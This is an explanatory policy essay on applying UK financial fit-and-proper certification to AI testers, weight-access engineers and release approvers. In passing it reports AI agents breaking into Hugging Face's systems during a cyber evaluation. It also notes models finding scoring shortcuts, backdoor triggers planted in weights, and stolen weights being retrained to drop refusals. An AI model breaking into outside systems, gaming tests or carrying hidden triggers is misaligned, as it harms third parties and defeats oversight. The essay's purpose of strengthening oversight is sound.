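# Fit-and-proper certification for technical staff in safety-critical AI roles

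## What the certification tier is and which AI jobs it might cover

Fit-and-proper certification is part of UK financial regulation. Before a bank puts someone into a job listed as risky, it must satisfy itself that the person is honest, competent and financially sound, and record that judgement in a dated certificate. It must repeat this at least once a year. The people who need certificates work below the top managers and include traders, mortgage and investment advisers, heads of large business units and the staff who approve trading software.

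Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also depend on staff below senior management whose mistakes or dishonesty could do serious damage. Some test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Others can access the files that make up the model, or sign off on its release. Certification, as used in banking, is one possible way to decide who may hold such jobs.

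### The three parts of the regime

The certificate is part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a set of rules that makes individuals in financial firms answerable for their conduct. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, runs the regime with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

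Senior managers, such as the chief executive and the heads of finance and risk, are the top layer of the regime. A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints one and must set out the person's duties in a Statement of Responsibilities, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025). The second layer is the certification tier, where the employer checks people itself and doesn't need the regulator's approval. In June 2025, about 139,000 people held certificates for some 262,000 functions, since one job can involve several.

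Those numbers partly explain the division of labour. In the 2024–25 financial year the FCA approved 5,264 applications for senior manager roles and the PRA 1,130, and firms were complaining about backlogs in that work as recently as 2023. A regulator that also had to vet every trader and adviser would need a far larger staff. The drawback of delegation is that the firm that profits from an employee's work also judges whether the employee is fit to do it.

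The third part, the Conduct Rules, binds almost everyone in a firm, including the people in the first two layers. In outline, staff must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, be open with regulators, treat customers fairly and observe proper standards of market conduct. Senior managers have further duties, such as taking reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control. Firms must also take "all reasonable steps" to make sure staff understand the rules (National Law Review, 2026). A breach of the Conduct Rules concerns something a person has already done, whereas the employer decides on a certificate before the person starts the new job.

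Parliament created the regime after the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the LIBOR scandal of 2012, in which traders had rigged a benchmark interest rate. Under the older Approved Persons Regime, the regulator itself approved individuals for a long list of roles, some well below the boardroom. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which reported in 2013, concluded that this gave a largely false impression of control, because the regulator had approved many people, yet when a bank failed it was hard to show that any one of them was responsible. The government accepted most of the Commission's recommendations and legislated the same year. The new regime has applied to banks since 2016. Insurers and then most other financial firms came under it between 2018 and 2021.

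### A mortgage adviser gets a certificate

In a hypothetical case, a building society wants to hire a mortgage adviser from a bank. The society first has to recognise that the job needs a certificate. The FCA's *The Certification Regime* lists eight kinds of certified role, one of which covers every activity for which the rules require a qualification, including mortgage advice.

Next the society asks the bank for a regulatory reference, which describes the adviser's conduct and fitness in a prescribed form. The bank must provide one, and the FCA expects it to do so as soon as reasonably practicable and within six weeks at the latest.

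The society then makes its own assessment. The FCA rulebook chapter *SYSC 27 Senior managers and certification regime* requires it to look in particular at the adviser's qualifications, training, competence and personal characteristics. A trainee who hasn't yet passed the exams still needs a certificate because they are already doing the job.

If the society is satisfied that the adviser is fit and proper for the function, it issues a certificate saying so, which can be an email. The certificate must also describe the part of the business in which she will work and give the dates between which it is valid. The law allows a maximum of twelve months, but a cautious employer may choose a shorter period. The society adds her name to its record of certificate holders, and she can start seeing customers. If the society decides not to issue a certificate, it must tell her in writing what it proposes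 to do about her position and why. It should also consider whether what it has learned calls for a report to the FCA.

The certificate covers a particular job at a particular employer. If the adviser wants to move from mortgages to investments six months later, the society must first check that she knows the new products, although it may rely on what it already knows about her integrity and finances. If she leaves for another firm, the new employer has to assess her from the start, with a reference from the society.

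The adviser's line manager also needs a certificate, unless he is already a senior manager, because managing a certified employee is itself a certified role. One named senior manager answers to the regulators for how the society runs the whole process.

### Three jobs at a frontier developer

One entry on the FCA's list is already close to AI work. A person needs a certificate to approve the deployment of a trading algorithm or a change to one. So does a person who decides whether the algorithm complies with the firm's obligations, which the FCA says includes validation and stress testing. If "AI model" replaced "trading algorithm", the entry would roughly describe a release approver and a tester. However, HM Treasury reports that many of the firms and others who answered a government call for evidence in 2023 thought algorithmic trading roles posed no material risk to the firm and should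 be removed from the tier.

Job titles and duties differ from one AI company to the next, but the work itself is easy enough to describe.

A dangerous-capability tester checks whether a model can help someone cause severe harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems or guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen. She might draft test questions with a biologist, build a closed computer network for the model to attack, and run the model on each task many times. She then reads the transcripts to see where the model succeeded, where it gave up, and whether it found a shortcut that makes the score meaningless. She often works with a version of the model that lacks the usual refusals, since refusals would hide what the model can do. Finally, she writes a report that compares the results with the thresholds at which the company has promised extra safeguards.

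The tester's most likely mistake is not testing the model thoroughly enough. If a tool breaks, the prompts are poor, or the model gets too few attempts, the score comes out too low, and the company may release a model that is more dangerous than its managers believe. A dishonest tester could produce the same low score on purpose by leaving out the runs that went badly for the company. She could also leak the hazardous test material or misuse the unrestricted model.

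The test can do damage too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Mint's *AI national security threat* recounts. The agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation at the time, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An accident of that size has many causes, and certifying whoever set up the test would affect only some of them.

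Engineers with access to model weights do more familiar work. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, stored as a set of very large files. These engineers store the files during training, move them between data centres, load them onto the servers that answer customers' requests, and fix failures in any of these steps, including at night. An engineer who can read the files can copy the model, and one who can write to them can change it. Someone who can only send the model questions can't copy the files directly.

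Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy. Carelessness can also expose the weights, through a storage folder with the wrong permissions or a password left in shared code. An engineer with write access could also tamper with the model, for example by training it to behave differently when a prompt contains a secret phrase, and ordinary testing might well miss the change.

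There is good evidence that insiders have taken secrets from AI companies, but much less that they have taken model weights. A former Google engineer was convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, according to Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*.

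The OpenAI case also illustrates the difficulty of deciding which staff the tier should cover. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports, citing people familiar with the company's practices, that anybody who could access OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. If so, far more staff may be able to do real harm than just those with access to the model weights.

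A release approver is someone whose sign-off the company needs before it deploys a model, publicly or internally. She receives a file containing the testers' report, a description of the safeguards, a list of known problems, and perhaps a dissenting note from a colleague. By signing, she judges that the evidence is good enough and the remaining risk is acceptable under the company's own policy. She may attach conditions, such as a limited release to selected customers first. In some companies, the chief executive or a committee of executives may make the final decision. The banking regime would treat people at that level as senior managers and apply certification to the staff below them.

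An approver can go wrong by treating a test that found no problems as proof that none exist, or by relying on results from an earlier version of the model. A dishonest approver might sign off knowing that the tests are incomplete, because a rival is about to launch. Either way, the consequences spread quickly, since a popular model reaches millions of people within days. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published.

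### What the law asks of these people now

As of late 2026, no law appears to impose a general duty on AI developers to certify any of these three groups. In the United States, where most leading developers are based, Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The nearest proposal is a Senate bill, S. 5601, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September. It would apply to companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts involving AI, if they have also spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that has. Their main duty, described in The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), would be to report their policies on personnel vetting, insider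 threats, access controls and the theft of model weights, and to recertify the information at least every 90 days. Unlike certification in banking, this would only require the company to confirm that its account of its own policies is up to date. The company would make no finding about any named employee, and a contractor with thin vetting could comply by describing it accurately. The bill would also introduce guidance for contractors, which *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes as voluntary.

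An amendment proposed in the House of Representatives in June similarly called for guidance that would identify the roles that need stronger security and address the vetting of the people in them. But the text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published states that the provision does not require contractors to adopt any personnel policy in the guidance.

Anthropic, another frontier developer, has circulated a draft bill that would require outside evaluators to register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review each large developer and its models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists other duties, including safety testing, published safety plans and whistleblower protection, but these all apply to the company, and its own testers and approvers would need no certificate.

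Outside Congress, calls for tighter control have mostly been about spies. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) want AI companies to restrict employees' access to sensitive information. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that risk-based vetting would let American laboratories keep hiring the best researchers from abroad. Banking certification has a wider purpose because it assesses competence as well as loyalty. A loyal tester who does sloppy work would pass a security check.

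On 22 October 2026 the FCA and the PRA proposed abolishing the original certification tier. Firms must still comply with it in full until Parliament changes the law and the regulators issue final rules, which National Law Review expects in 2027.

Three questions remain about the AI jobs. Could the tier apply to them at all, given how the law defines a certified role and who would have the power to impose the duty? How would an employer's certificate relate to a professional licence, which a person carries from one job to the next? What would the employee have to declare, and the employer check and sign, for a yearly renewal to be worthwhile?

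## How a role comes into scope and who could impose the duty

In banking, the regulator decides which kinds of work need a certificate, and each firm identifies the staff who do it. The regulator's power comes from section 63E of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the main statute on UK financial regulation. The section deals with harm to financial firms and their customers and applies only to companies that already need permission to operate. An AI version would have to change both the harm it deals with and the companies it applies to.

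### The test in section 63E

The FCA or the PRA may list a role only if it is not a senior management function. The role must also involve some aspect of a regulated activity, such as taking deposits or advising on investments, and that aspect must carry a risk of significant harm to the firm or any of its customers.

The section covers work that "might involve" such harm, so a possible risk is enough. The requirement depends on the work, so even a cautious trader with a spotless record needs a certificate. "Customer" includes people who are only thinking of using the firm's services, but it excludes bystanders, such as the taxpayers who paid to rescue banks in 2008.

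Once a role is on the list, the firm must take reasonable care that no employee performs it without a valid certificate. A bank that overlooks one trader in a reorganisation has therefore not necessarily broken the law, although it would need to show that it had a sensible way of identifying staff who need certificates. The regulators must keep their lists under review and use them to minimise the risk that unfit people hold jobs in which they could do harm.

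The FCA's *SYSC 27.7 Specification of functions* contains eight entries.

| Certification function | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| CASS oversight | The person who oversees how the firm safeguards clients' money and assets |
| Proprietary trader | Traders who deal on the firm's own account and could cause it or its customers significant harm |
| Significant management | Heads of important business units, including support units such as IT |
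| Functions requiring qualifications | Staff whose work legally requires an exam, such as mortgage advisers |
| Managers of certification employees | Anyone who supervises a certified person, directly or through others |
| Material risk takers | Staff whose work has a material effect on the firm's risks |
| Client-dealing | Staff who advise clients, arrange deals or manage investments for them |
| Algorithmic trading | Staff who approve trading algorithms or check that they comply with the rules |

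A firm can tell from a job description whether some of these entries apply. Material risk takers are harder to identify because the test is how much a person's work affects the firm's overall risk, regardless of job title. The FCA takes the definition from the rules on pay in financial firms, which cover the same people because a large bonus can tempt them to take excessive risks with the firm's money. For banks, a separate regulation sets out criteria for identifying them.

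A test based on influence would be useful at an AI developer. An engineer with no staff and a modest title might choose the data for the last stage of a model's training, and so affect how dangerous the model is more than most managers do. The test would cover that engineer, but a list confined to testers, engineers with access to model weights and release approvers would not. However, each company would have to judge who has influence, and two companies could reach different answers about the same job.

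The entries also overlap. One person can be both a qualified adviser and a material risk taker, and until recently a firm had to certify her for each. In 2026 the FCA decided to remove this requirement for overlapping functions, a change it had estimated would cut the number of certified roles by around 15%. Working out who belongs in the tier takes effort every year, and Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) lists that work among the costs firms would save if the tier were abolished.

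The list of functions may remain in use even if certification ends. Under the PRA's proposals of October 2026, banks and insurers would stop certifying people but would still have to take reasonable steps to ensure that staff in the same functions are "of good repute and integrity", according to the National Law Review. A regulator can therefore require that a dangerous role be held by someone trustworthy without also requiring an annual certificate for that person.

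### How far down other countries go

Ireland's fitness and probity regime also covers staff well below board level. It dates from 2010 and applies to people in key and customer-facing positions, according to the Central Bank of Ireland. The law calls these jobs controlled functions. They fall into eleven categories, and each firm must keep a register of who performs which, according to a 2023 Central Bank text reproduced by Better Regulation.

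An Irish firm may not let anyone perform a controlled function until it has certified that the person meets the Central Bank's standards, and it must revoke the certification if it is no longer satisfied that they do, according to legalblog.ie's *Fitness & Probity 2023*. Unlike the UK tier, the duty covers the most senior posts, which also need the Central Bank's prior approval. The Irish categories are not easy to apply. When the Central Bank consulted on changes to the regime, firms asked it to clarify how to identify the people in controlled functions, according to William Fry's *Fitness and Probity*.

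Singapore relies on non-binding guidelines for the whole layer of staff below senior managers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, tells firms in its *Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct* that they should make sure their "material risk personnel" are fit and proper. These are people whose decisions or activities could significantly affect the firm's safety and soundness or harm a large segment of its customers or other stakeholders. A firm that ignores the guidelines commits no offence, but the regulator can take the failure into account when it assesses the firm.

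Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, enacted in 2023, applies to directors and senior executives, whom firms must register with the regulators. Unlike the UK regime, it does not require certification for the traders and advisers beneath them. Several countries have borrowed parts of the UK regime but none has copied all of it, as Mondaq's *The King's Speech* points out.

An AI law on the Australian pattern would be much simpler to write. It would name the executive in charge of security and the one in charge of safety testing, and leave each to choose their own staff under threat of a penalty. That might be enough for testers, whose work their superiors can read and repeat. It is less convincing for engineers with access to model weights, who could copy them before any executive knew something was wrong.

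### Harm to people who are not customers

Most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no dealings with the company that made it. If somebody uses a stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, the attack could harm patients who are not the developer's customers. Outsiders can also be harmed when no model is stolen, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test.

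The banking wording would often cover such cases, because a disaster that hurts the public would also hurt the developer through lawsuits and lost business. But the scope of a safety rule with that wording would depend on whether anyone could trace the harm back to the company and make it pay. The rule would work worst where a risky decision was profitable, such as when an approver releases a model early to beat a rival and other people bear the harm.

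Including harm to the public would bring too many roles into scope, since almost any popular product might do significant harm to somebody. A chatbot can give bad medical advice, but certifying everyone who works on one would be pointless. An AI test therefore needs a higher threshold. One possible threshold is the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, which starts at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.

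A hypothetical rewrite of the test could require a certificate for any role that involves testing, storing, changing or releasing a frontier model, if poor or dishonest work in that role could contribute to severe harm to the public. The word "contribute" matters because a tester rarely causes harm directly. The harm comes later, when other people rely on her report.

Section 63E also excludes senior managers, because a regulator has already vetted them. No regulator vets the executives of an AI developer, so copying this exclusion unchanged into an AI law would leave a gap. If the chief scientist made the final decision on release, the most powerful approver would go unchecked. Under the FCA's rules, a chief risk officer at a smaller financial firm doesn't need the regulator's approval but generally falls into the certification tier instead. An AI law could treat executives the same way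 until an approval system for them existed, though the board would have to issue the certificate, since an employee can hardly be expected to refuse her own boss a certificate.

### Titles, permissions and decisions

Job titles are the easiest basis for a list of covered roles, but probably the worst. Several AI companies give most of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", which doesn't show what a person can do. A company could also take someone out of scope by renaming the job.

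For model weights, system permissions are a better way to identify who needs a certificate. The company's access-control software already records who can read or change the files, so an auditor could compare that record with the list of certificates and look for names that appear in only one of them. Permissions change daily, so an annual list would soon be out of date. The company could solve this by having the software refuse access to anyone without a current certificate.

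A rule tied to permissions also gives the company a reason to grant fewer of them, because each engineer who loses unneeded access is one fewer person to assess. The choice of permissions matters, though. A rule that covered only people who can copy the complete weights would miss those who can change the code that controls access to them.

Release approvers are distinguished by their right to approve or refuse a release, though they may have no special access to any system. The company can find this right in its release policy and confirm it from past sign-offs. The formal right can be misleading if the named approver always follows a colleague's recommendation, so an auditor should also check who actually decided the last few disputed releases.

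Testers fit neither description well, because many have no access to the weights and in principle they only advise. Whether they are in scope would have to depend on the task. The scope could include anyone who designs, runs or interprets a dangerous capability test that the company will rely on to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards. A researcher who runs the same test out of curiosity would stay out of scope until the company started to use her results.

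The FCA's rules on client-dealing exclude some people who arrange deals or help manage investments, if their work involves no significant discretion, judgement or technical skill. The same exclusion would make sense for an assistant who copies test scores into a spreadsheet. It would be a mistake for staff with access to model weights, because a technician who replaces disks in a data centre may have no discretion but could still take a disk containing the weights.

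A hypothetical developer has 40 testers, 120 people with access to model weights and 15 release approvers, which makes 175 certified roles. Ten people hold two roles each, perhaps because some testers need the weights of a model they must retrain before testing, so the developer has 165 people to certify. It would check each person's honesty once but would have to assess competence 175 times, since a good tester may know little about securing files.

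If the developer also followed the banking rule on managers, it would need to certify those who supervise these people. With one manager for every eight staff, that could add about 21 people, minus any already certified as approvers. Halving the number of people with weight access would reduce the 165 to 105, provided the ten with two roles kept both. But if 1,000 employees could read the training code and the company decided that this was dangerous too, the tier would be about six times as large. For a developer of this size, the decision about access would affect the cost far more than anything in the assessment form.

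### No authorisation to build on

Section 63E places its duty on an "authorised person", meaning a firm that has permission to carry on a regulated financial activity. The FCA and the PRA can list roles only in connection with such an activity. They can't add "training a frontier model" to the list, because it isn't a regulated activity and an AI developer doesn't need authorisation to do it.

The existing rules do not cover an AI developer's staff, even when a bank depends on the developer's AI. If a bank bought a trading model from an AI developer, the bank employee who approved its use for trading would need a certificate, but the engineers who built it would not.

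Authorisation gives the regulator a list of the firms it supervises, a right to see their records and a severe sanction, since a bank that loses its permission has to close. A certificate is meaningful partly because a supervisor may ask to see the evidence behind it. At an AI company with no supervisor, the same certificate would be an internal personnel record.

Legislators could impose the duty without first creating a full licensing system. British health and safety law places duties on employers in general without requiring each to hold a licence, and inspectors can still visit and prosecute. A certification law for AI could work the same way if it defined which developers it covered, gave a public body power to inspect them, and set a penalty. It would lack the threat of closure, so the penalty would have to be large enough to matter to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

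### Where the duty could come from

A new statute is the most complete route but also the slowest. It could require developers to give references for former employees and protect developers who do so honestly. It could also let a regulator revise the list of roles, which matters because jobs in the industry change within months. The UK experience is a reason to keep that detail out of the statute. HM Treasury now wants to take the whole tier, including the annual renewal, out of primary legislation so that the regulators can design something more flexible in their own rulebooks.

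The effort to undo the tier shows how slow legislation can be. The government began its review of the regime in December 2022. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports that the regulators aim to publish final rules by 30 June 2027 and put them into practice about six months later, if Parliament passes the necessary bill in time. A law that created new duties for a powerful industry would be unlikely to move faster unless a disaster made it urgent.

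An enforceable certification requirement could take fewer steps in American states. California's act requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights. The act contains no duty to certify anyone, and the legislature would have to amend it to add one. But a developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework barred anyone without a current certificate from reading model weights, the state's attorney general could enforce that rule.

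This is probably the most realistic route for now, since it needs only one willing company and no new law. It is also fragile, because the company can change its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, and the promise doesn't bind rivals that never made it.

In the European Union, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice could serve a similar purpose. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way. The Code covers the qualifications of evaluation teams and threats from insiders. A developer could offer certificates as evidence on both points, but the Code doesn't require them, and any fine would be for breaking the Act.

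Customers could also ask for certification. The Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers would require only reporting, but a contract could bar uncertified staff from working on any model the customer uses. The Pentagon and a few very large companies might have the bargaining power to get such a term. But one customer's contract might not cover the developer's other models, and the public might never see its terms.

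An insurer could refuse to cover the theft of model weights unless the developer certified the people with access to them. Before lowering a premium, the insurer would want to know whether certified staff cause fewer losses, but too few thefts of weights are publicly known to answer that with data.

Finally, a developer could start issuing certificates itself. It needs no permission to assess its own staff or to keep uncertified people away from its model weights. But it can't, on its own, compel a rival to give a frank reference. Unlike a bank, an AI company has no duty to give one, and it may confirm little more than dates and a job title for fear that its former employee will sue. Developers could agree on a common reference form, though they would need legal advice before exchanging information about one another's staff.

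### Contractors, outside evaluators and staff abroad

The duty in section 63E also covers some contractors, so firms cannot avoid it simply by not hiring people as employees. The section's definition of an employee includes anyone who personally provides services to the firm and is subject to its supervision, direction or control in how they do so. Under the same wording, a freelance security engineer who takes daily instructions from an AI developer would count as an employee, even if an agency paid her.

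The gap arises when the developer buys a service that the supplier runs. Frontier developers often keep models in data centres that belong to cloud companies. A technician there takes orders from the cloud company, so the developer has no basis for assessing his character and may not know his name. A law could put the duty on the cloud company instead, or oblige the developer to encrypt the weights so that the technician can't read them. Encryption would be better where it works, because it protects against dishonest people whom the checks miss.

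Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory may see unreleased models and sensitive test results, and some may need access comparable to that of staff, so the developer has good reason to want them vetted. But if the developer issued the certificates itself, it could remove a critical evaluator by finding her unfit. The banking definition doesn't solve this problem because it would cover only evaluators subject to the developer's direction and control, who would not be independent.

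The evaluator's own organisation could certify her, and the developer could then rely on that certificate when it grants access. Some public body would have to handle disputes, because a developer might still refuse entry on security grounds. The register of outside evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill could be a place for this, although registering an organisation is different from finding each of its employees fit and proper.

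Whether a certification duty covers staff abroad depends partly on which country makes the law. The FCA's certification rules have a territorial limit for most functions but none for material risk takers at UK firms. A trader in New York who can put a British bank at risk therefore needs a certificate, and if her job also falls under another function, the limit doesn't apply to that function either. The same approach would suit roles with access to model weights, because an engineer can copy them from any office with a network connection.

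A certification law helps only a country that has authority over the company. Suppose an American developer had a London office and the UK passed such a law for AI. Britain could readily apply it to the London staff, but would have far more trouble enforcing it against the engineers in California who had most of the access to the developer's AI systems. Privacy or employment law in some countries might also prevent the developer from making certain checks, and it would then have to decide whether staff there should have access at all.

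### Who answers for an AI agent

AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now do part of the work in all three jobs. They write test code and read transcripts, repair failed data transfers, and draft the summaries that approvers read. Section 63E covers only people, and fitness and propriety make little sense for software, which has no finances to check or career to lose. A developer should use engineering controls to test an agent and limit what it can access, and a certificate would add nothing to those controls.

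Whether an AI role comes into scope should depend on how much power the person controls, even if they do little of the work themselves. The banking rules are an unhelpful guide because, according to the FCA, the client-dealing function's exclusion for work that needs little judgement probably covers a role that is "simple or largely automated". An engineer who used to move model weights between data centres by hand might now spend ten minutes a day starting agents that do it for him. His job has become largely automated, but a mistake in his instructions could now affect every data centre overnight.

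Several people could hold the certificate. Suppose an AI agent with permission to move model weights copies them into a folder that outsiders can read. An engineer started the agent a week earlier, a colleague on another team gave it the permission, and a manager is responsible for both. If the law named none of them, each could plausibly blame one of the others.

The engineer who started an agent is usually the best person to be certified and take responsibility for it, because she decided what it should do and can stop it. The company could refuse to run any agent with access to weights unless a certified person had accepted responsibility for it, and could limit the agent to that person's existing permissions. Whoever sets agents' permissions needs a certificate too, since one careless setting could give a thousand agents access to the weights. A law could extend the banking rule on managers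 to people who supervise agents doing certified work.

A serious objection is that one person can supervise three agents attentively but not three hundred, so naming her on a certificate might only give the company someone to blame. The rule would need to limit how much one person can take on, perhaps to the number of agents she can realistically check and shut down during a shift. Nobody yet knows what that number should be, and it will depend on how reliable the agents are and how well other software monitors them.

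The answer is simpler for testers and approvers, because their work ends in a judgement that somebody has to sign. A tester may let an agent read ten thousand transcripts, but she should check enough of them herself to know how often the agent is wrong. An approver may read an agent's summary first, but if she reads nothing else, the agent has in effect made the decision, and the company has certified a person who didn't make it.

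## What "fit and proper" would test

When a job needs a certificate, the employer must consider the person's qualifications, training, competence and personal characteristics. These four criteria come from section 63F of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*.

Section 63F sets no standard for any of these. It refers firms to the regulators' rules. The FCA explains how it expects firms to judge people in its Handbook, where *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* gives the main considerations as honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. An AI law that copied only section 63F would require developers to check for qualities that nobody had defined.

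FIT is guidance, and its criteria are not a complete list. Firms should apply them to the job the person actually does, because the same history can rule someone out of one job but not another. The assessor should therefore have an up-to-date job description.

### Honesty, integrity and reputation

Under the FCA Handbook's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation*, a firm should consider criminal convictions, adverse findings and settlements in civil cases, disciplinary action by regulators or professional bodies, dismissals, and bans on acting as a company director. It should also consider whether the person has been truthful with regulators. Firms should check for convictions where possible and contact previous employers, since a candidate may not disclose past problems.

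A conviction doesn't disqualify anyone automatically. The firm should look at how serious the offence was and what led to it, the person's explanation, its relevance to the job, how long ago it happened and any evidence of rehabilitation. The FCA considers even a small fraud likely to make a person unfit, though.

For breaches of financial rules, firms should also consider whether the person broke the rule knowingly or more than once, and whether illness or life events played a part. Suppose a professional body reprimanded a mortgage adviser nine years ago for backdating a client's form. If he admitted it, retrained and has had a clean record since, his employer could reasonably certify him. If he had backdated forms at three firms in a row, the pattern would count heavily against him even if no client had lost money.

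Most of this would carry over to AI work with little change. Falsifying a test result is dishonest whether or not a regulator has a rule against it. Breaches of a developer's access rules vary more, but the FCA's factors help separate serious cases from minor ones. An engineer might copy a model's weights to his own laptop so he can work at the weekend, knowing the company forbids it. He may mean no harm, but he has shown he will ignore the rule when it is inconvenient. An engineer who sets a folder's permissions wrongly and reports it within the hour has made a mistake, and her report should count in her favour.

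The FCA's list includes whether a regulator or government body has interviewed the person during an investigation, and the wording is broad enough to cover witnesses. Copying this item into an AI law would do harm. After an accident with an AI model, investigators would want to interview everyone who was on duty. If an interview went on their record, the people who knew most would have a reason to avoid the investigators.

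### Harassment, violence and private life

On 1 September 2026 a new FCA rule extended the Conduct Rules on non-financial misconduct, such as bullying and harassment, to about 37,000 non-bank firms, according to CMS's *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services*. The Conduct Rules had traditionally applied only to those firms' regulated activities. Serious misconduct between colleagues can now breach them too, but the law firm Birketts notes that the change is not retrospective. In December 2025 the FCA also published final guidance, which it said firms had asked for, as *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services* (2025).

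FIT changed on the same day. The list of relevant matters now includes court or tribunal findings of harassment, victimisation or discrimination, and similar findings, including bullying, from an employer's disciplinary process. Firms should also give particular consideration to violent, sexual and racially motivated offences. The offences previously listed for particular consideration mostly involved dishonesty and financial crime.

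Conduct in private life can count against a person's fitness if it creates a material risk that they will break the rules at work. The FCA Handbook treats dishonesty as relevant wherever it happens. Very serious conduct may count even when the person is unlikely to repeat it, because employing them could damage public confidence in the industry. Firms generally don't have to monitor their employees' private lives or social media. They should look into a private matter only for a good reason, such as a plausible allegation that would call the person's fitness into question.

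An AI developer has its own reason to care about bullying, because a junior tester who fears her manager may hesitate to tell him that a model has failed. The limits on how far the test reaches into private life matter at least as much, because many people who work on AI have strong public opinions about whether their employers should be building it. Under the FCA's guidance, lawfully expressing controversial views on social media does not put a person's fitness in doubt, even if the views upset her colleagues. An AI scheme should keep that protection and say expressly that it covers criticism of the employer.

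### Competence and enough time

Under the FCA Handbook's *FIT 2 Main assessment criteria*, firms assessing a person's competence should consider any training requirements for the role, whether her experience and training show that she can do it, and whether she has enough time for it. A past failure caused by inexperience counts for less once she has had the training she lacked.

AI developers have no generally accepted exam for testers, release approvers or engineers with access to model weights, so they would have to judge people mostly by their work. For example, a developer could give a tester an old evaluation with a known fault, such as a broken tool that made the model's score too low, and see whether she finds it.

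The question about time may be the most useful part of this criterion. Even a skilled approver can't properly judge 300 pages she receives the evening before a launch, and a tester can't do three weeks of work in three days. The employer controls the timetable in both cases, so an honest assessment would lead it to move the deadline or add staff.

### Debt, bribery and threats

Evidence of financial unsoundness includes bankruptcy, arrangements with creditors, and court judgments not paid within a reasonable time. The FCA doesn't normally ask candidates to list what they own and owe, and it doesn't hold limited means against them. An adviser doesn't need to explain a student loan or an overdraft, but if he has ignored a court order to repay a former client, the firm should want to know why.

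Banks can defend this test because many of their staff handle customers' money or advise them on it. At an AI developer, debt would matter mainly as a sign that somebody could bribe an employee to copy a model or hide a result, and it is a poor sign of that. A criminal who threatens an engineer's parents doesn't need the engineer to be short of money, and a spy can offer a well-paid researcher a laboratory of his own. A debt check would also flag someone who went bankrupt after a divorce.

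It would be better to ask staff directly about what worries the employer. Those in certified roles could declare outside payments, approaches from strangers who want technical information, and threats to themselves or their families. Security vetting would cover some of the same issues for engineers with access to weights. The company would need to promise that nobody loses a certificate merely for reporting an approach, or the people under most pressure would keep quiet.

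### Shares and unwelcome results

FIT has no heading for conflicts of interest, which other financial rules cover. In AI, the assessment itself should cover them, because staff often hold shares or options in the company whose models they judge. If a hypothetical approver held shares worth £4 million and a successful launch would raise the company's value by 5%, her approval could be worth £200,000 to her.

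A developer can't bar everyone who owns shares from approving releases, because it would have few people left, and owning shares isn't a character flaw. But it could record the size of each approver's holding, avoid tying approvers' bonuses to launch dates, and stop them selling shares for some months after a release they approved. They would then bear some of the loss if the model turned out to be dangerous.

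The other missing quality is a willingness to report bad results. The FCA's nearest criterion is candour with regulators, which most AI staff have never had a chance to show. A developer could instead check whether the unfavourable runs in a tester's logs also appear in her reports, or whether an engineer's past mistakes came to light because he reported them. An interview question about courage would mostly measure skill at interviews. The work record is also incomplete evidence, since a tester whose models have all behaved well has had no bad results to report.

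### What a former employer must disclose

Former employers hold much of the evidence about a person. The FCA Handbook's *SYSC 22 Regulatory references* requires a firm that wants to certify someone to take reasonable steps to obtain references from her current employer and everyone who employed her in the past six years. The firm should normally have these references before it issues the certificate. It must also ask employers outside financial services, although they may refuse to say much.

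A former employer under the regime must state on the prescribed form which certified or senior roles the person held, whether it ever found her unfit for one, and whether it disciplined her for unfitness or a breach of the Conduct Rules. Discipline here means a formal written warning, suspension, dismissal, or a reduction or recovery of pay. The employer must also disclose anything else it reasonably considers relevant to her fitness.

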